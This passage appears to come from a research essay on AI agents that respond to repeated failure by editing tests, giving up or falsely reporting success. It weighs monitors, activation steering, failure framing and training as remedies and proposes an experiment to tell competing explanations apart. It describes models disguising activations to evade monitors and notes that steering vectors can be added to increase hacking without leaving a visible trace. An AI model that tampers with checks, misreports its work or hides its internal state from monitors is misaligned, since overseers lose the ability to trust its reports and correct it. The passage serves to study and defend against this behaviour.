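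Developers can check whether a monitor is failing by comparing its alarms with records of edits to the tests. They should also avoid training a model to keep the monitor's reading low. Meek and colleagues warn that capable models can learn to disguise their activations under such pressure, and the edits would then continue without setting off alarms.

### Steering during the task

Steering takes effect immediately, without retraining. Capping changes the activations only when they pass a limit, but a limit set for one kind of task may not suit another. When Meek's team moved their vectors from coding to written requests, they needed 91 of their 400 examples to choose new settings.

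The more serious drawback is that strong steering stopped Qwen from noticing failure, which a cheating rate alone cannot measure. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues recommend evaluating such remedies on tasks where success depends on noticing failure.

### Changing how failure looks to the model

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also suggest changing how an agent learns of its failures, because they think task badness reflects how the model interprets its progress, not just how often it has failed. In Jhaveri's puzzle experiments, the user rejected each answer with "Still wrong. Think harder." The invoice agent might instead be told that nineteen tests pass, the last one contradicts the instructions, and it may hand the task back.

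Changing the prompt requires no access to the model's activations and leaves the evidence of failure in place. Some of the best results so far came from giving GPT-5 the option to call for a human and giving Qwen a page of principles. Meek and colleagues expect prompts to lose force in long runs, because the system may shorten its record of earlier text or other agents may give conflicting instructions. A gentle message could also understate a serious fault. Developers can check for these problems by presenting the same failure in several ways, including as a raw test log, both early and late in a run. If the agent behaves well only after the gentle version, the gentle wording has not changed how it handles failure in general.

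### Changing training

Training could produce a more lasting change. Jhaveri's team trained Gemma on 6,000 calm solutions and 1,500 review exercises, then compared it with the original model after seven rejections. The trained model misbehaved 18.5 percentage points less often. Both models continued the same conversations, so calmer earlier replies from the trained model cannot explain the difference.

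Other versions became worse at correcting errors, so a developer needs to test error correction alongside misbehaviour. Training might also remove the outward signs of a state but leave the tendency to misbehave, which would make the problem harder to detect. A warning sign would be that the model writes more calmly but neither its internal readings nor what it does to files improves.

Jhaveri and colleagues recommend giving a model a history of success or failure before some evaluations, because a fresh copy is in only one of the states the model may reach in use. A low state may lead to cheating or giving up, and a high state to flattery or too much compliance.

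On the present evidence, it makes sense to start by changing how failure is presented and to use readings as a check, since neither interferes with the model's record of its progress. Steering during a task is harder to justify as the main safeguard, because it can stop the model from recognizing failure as well as from cheating.

### Misuse and welfare

Researchers can subtract a vector to reduce cheating, but someone else could add the same vector to increase it. Meek and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their methods to make open-weight models, which anyone can download, hack more, but they judge that the defensive value outweighs this risk. Someone with the weights could also fine-tune a model to misbehave, but steering is quicker and easier to switch off. Steering also leaves no trace in the prompt. Tagliabue's prompts contained no jailbreak or role-play instruction, so a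 moderator who saw only the conversation would find nothing to explain the harmful choices.

Researchers might be creating states that matter morally. In *AI Wellbeing*, the Center for AI Safety warns that its method for making euphorics, inputs that raise a model's wellbeing, can also make inputs that lower it. The Center advises against research that minimises wellbeing unless it has "strong community buy-in". It made some of these harmful inputs to test its measures, but does not think others should scale up this work by default.

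Tagliabue and colleagues take precautions without claiming that models suffer. They commit to using, where possible, the lowest dose that produces a measurable response, and to avoiding needless repetition and unnecessarily extreme scenarios. These limits are also good experimental practice, since lower doses produce states closer to natural ones.

### An experiment to separate the views

An experimenter could start from the invoice task with two planted bugs, which an agent can solve only by noticing a failure. Allowing or forbidding the agent to edit the tests, and separately to hand the task back, would give four versions. In a fifth version, the agent would have both permissions but the tests would contradict each other, so handing the task back would be the right response.

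Each agent would receive one of three interventions:

- **Present-state value.** The experimenter raises the value axis on the agent's own tokens, starting either during an honest repair or after the agent has opened the test file.
- **Value of tampering.** The agent chooses its next step from a written list. The experimenter steers only the words for editing the test, using a vector that has already changed choices between harmless tasks.
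- **Prediction error.** A program chooses the agent's moves in several practice rounds, some of which include a test edit. The experimenter raises a prediction-error feature on the words that report the result of each edit, then stops steering before the agent chooses for itself.

The prediction-error condition needs a second group that gets the same boost in the same rounds, but on unrelated words, much as Steinberg's team stimulated some rats between trials. If only the first group later edits more tests, the boost has acted as an error signal about the edit. If both groups do, the boost has probably just left a trace in the stored activations.

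All three interventions also need to be compared with no steering, steering along many random directions, and steering with an unrelated emotion such as nostalgia, at both natural and larger strengths. The experimenter would count test edits, returned tasks, repairs of the second bug and false reports of success.

| View | Raise present-state value | Raise the value of tampering | Raise the error after tampering |
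| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent maximises expected reward | The choice between repair and tampering stays the same. The agent quits less if the value of quitting is fixed. | It tampers more at once. | It tampers more in later rounds. |
| Reward shaped the agent but is not its goal | Nothing changes unless the agent uses the estimate. | Nothing changes unless it compares options by value. | Any effect ends with the conversation, unless this happens during training. |
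| Functional welfare | It tampers and quits less, but may miss failures. | Little changes. | Its tone improves briefly. |
| Confidence in the current approach | It continues with the repair or the tampering, whichever it has begun. | Little changes. | It continues its present course while the boost lasts. |
| Type of situation | The effect depends on the situation the vector suggests. | It tampers more if the edit now seems permitted. | The boost has a similar effect on any words. |

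Han's team found no separate value for each option, so Williams also suggests that the maze axis might represent only whether to persist or switch. If so, lowering it would make the agent abandon the honest repair, but something else would determine whether it edits the test or hands the task back. The version with both permissions would test this.

The experimenter would also need to know what the steering had changed inside the model. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes probes that separate a model's assessment of whether a solution is correct from its prediction of how the solution will score. The probes run while the model assesses a fixed solution, so the results do not depend on what the model would have written itself. For a lookup table that passes all twenty tests, an accurate model should produce a low correctness reading and a high score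 reading. If steering raises the correctness reading for broken code, it has damaged the model's ability to recognise failure.

The versions with locked tests would show the same damage in the agent's behaviour. Suppose raising present-state value reduces tampering when the agent can edit the tests. If it also makes the agent miss the second bug when the tests are locked, the agent may be tampering less because it no longer notices failures. If the agent hands back more solvable tasks, it may be giving up sooner. Steering would have made the agent safer only if the agent tampered less and still found the second bug as often, reported failures accurately and handed back the impossible task.
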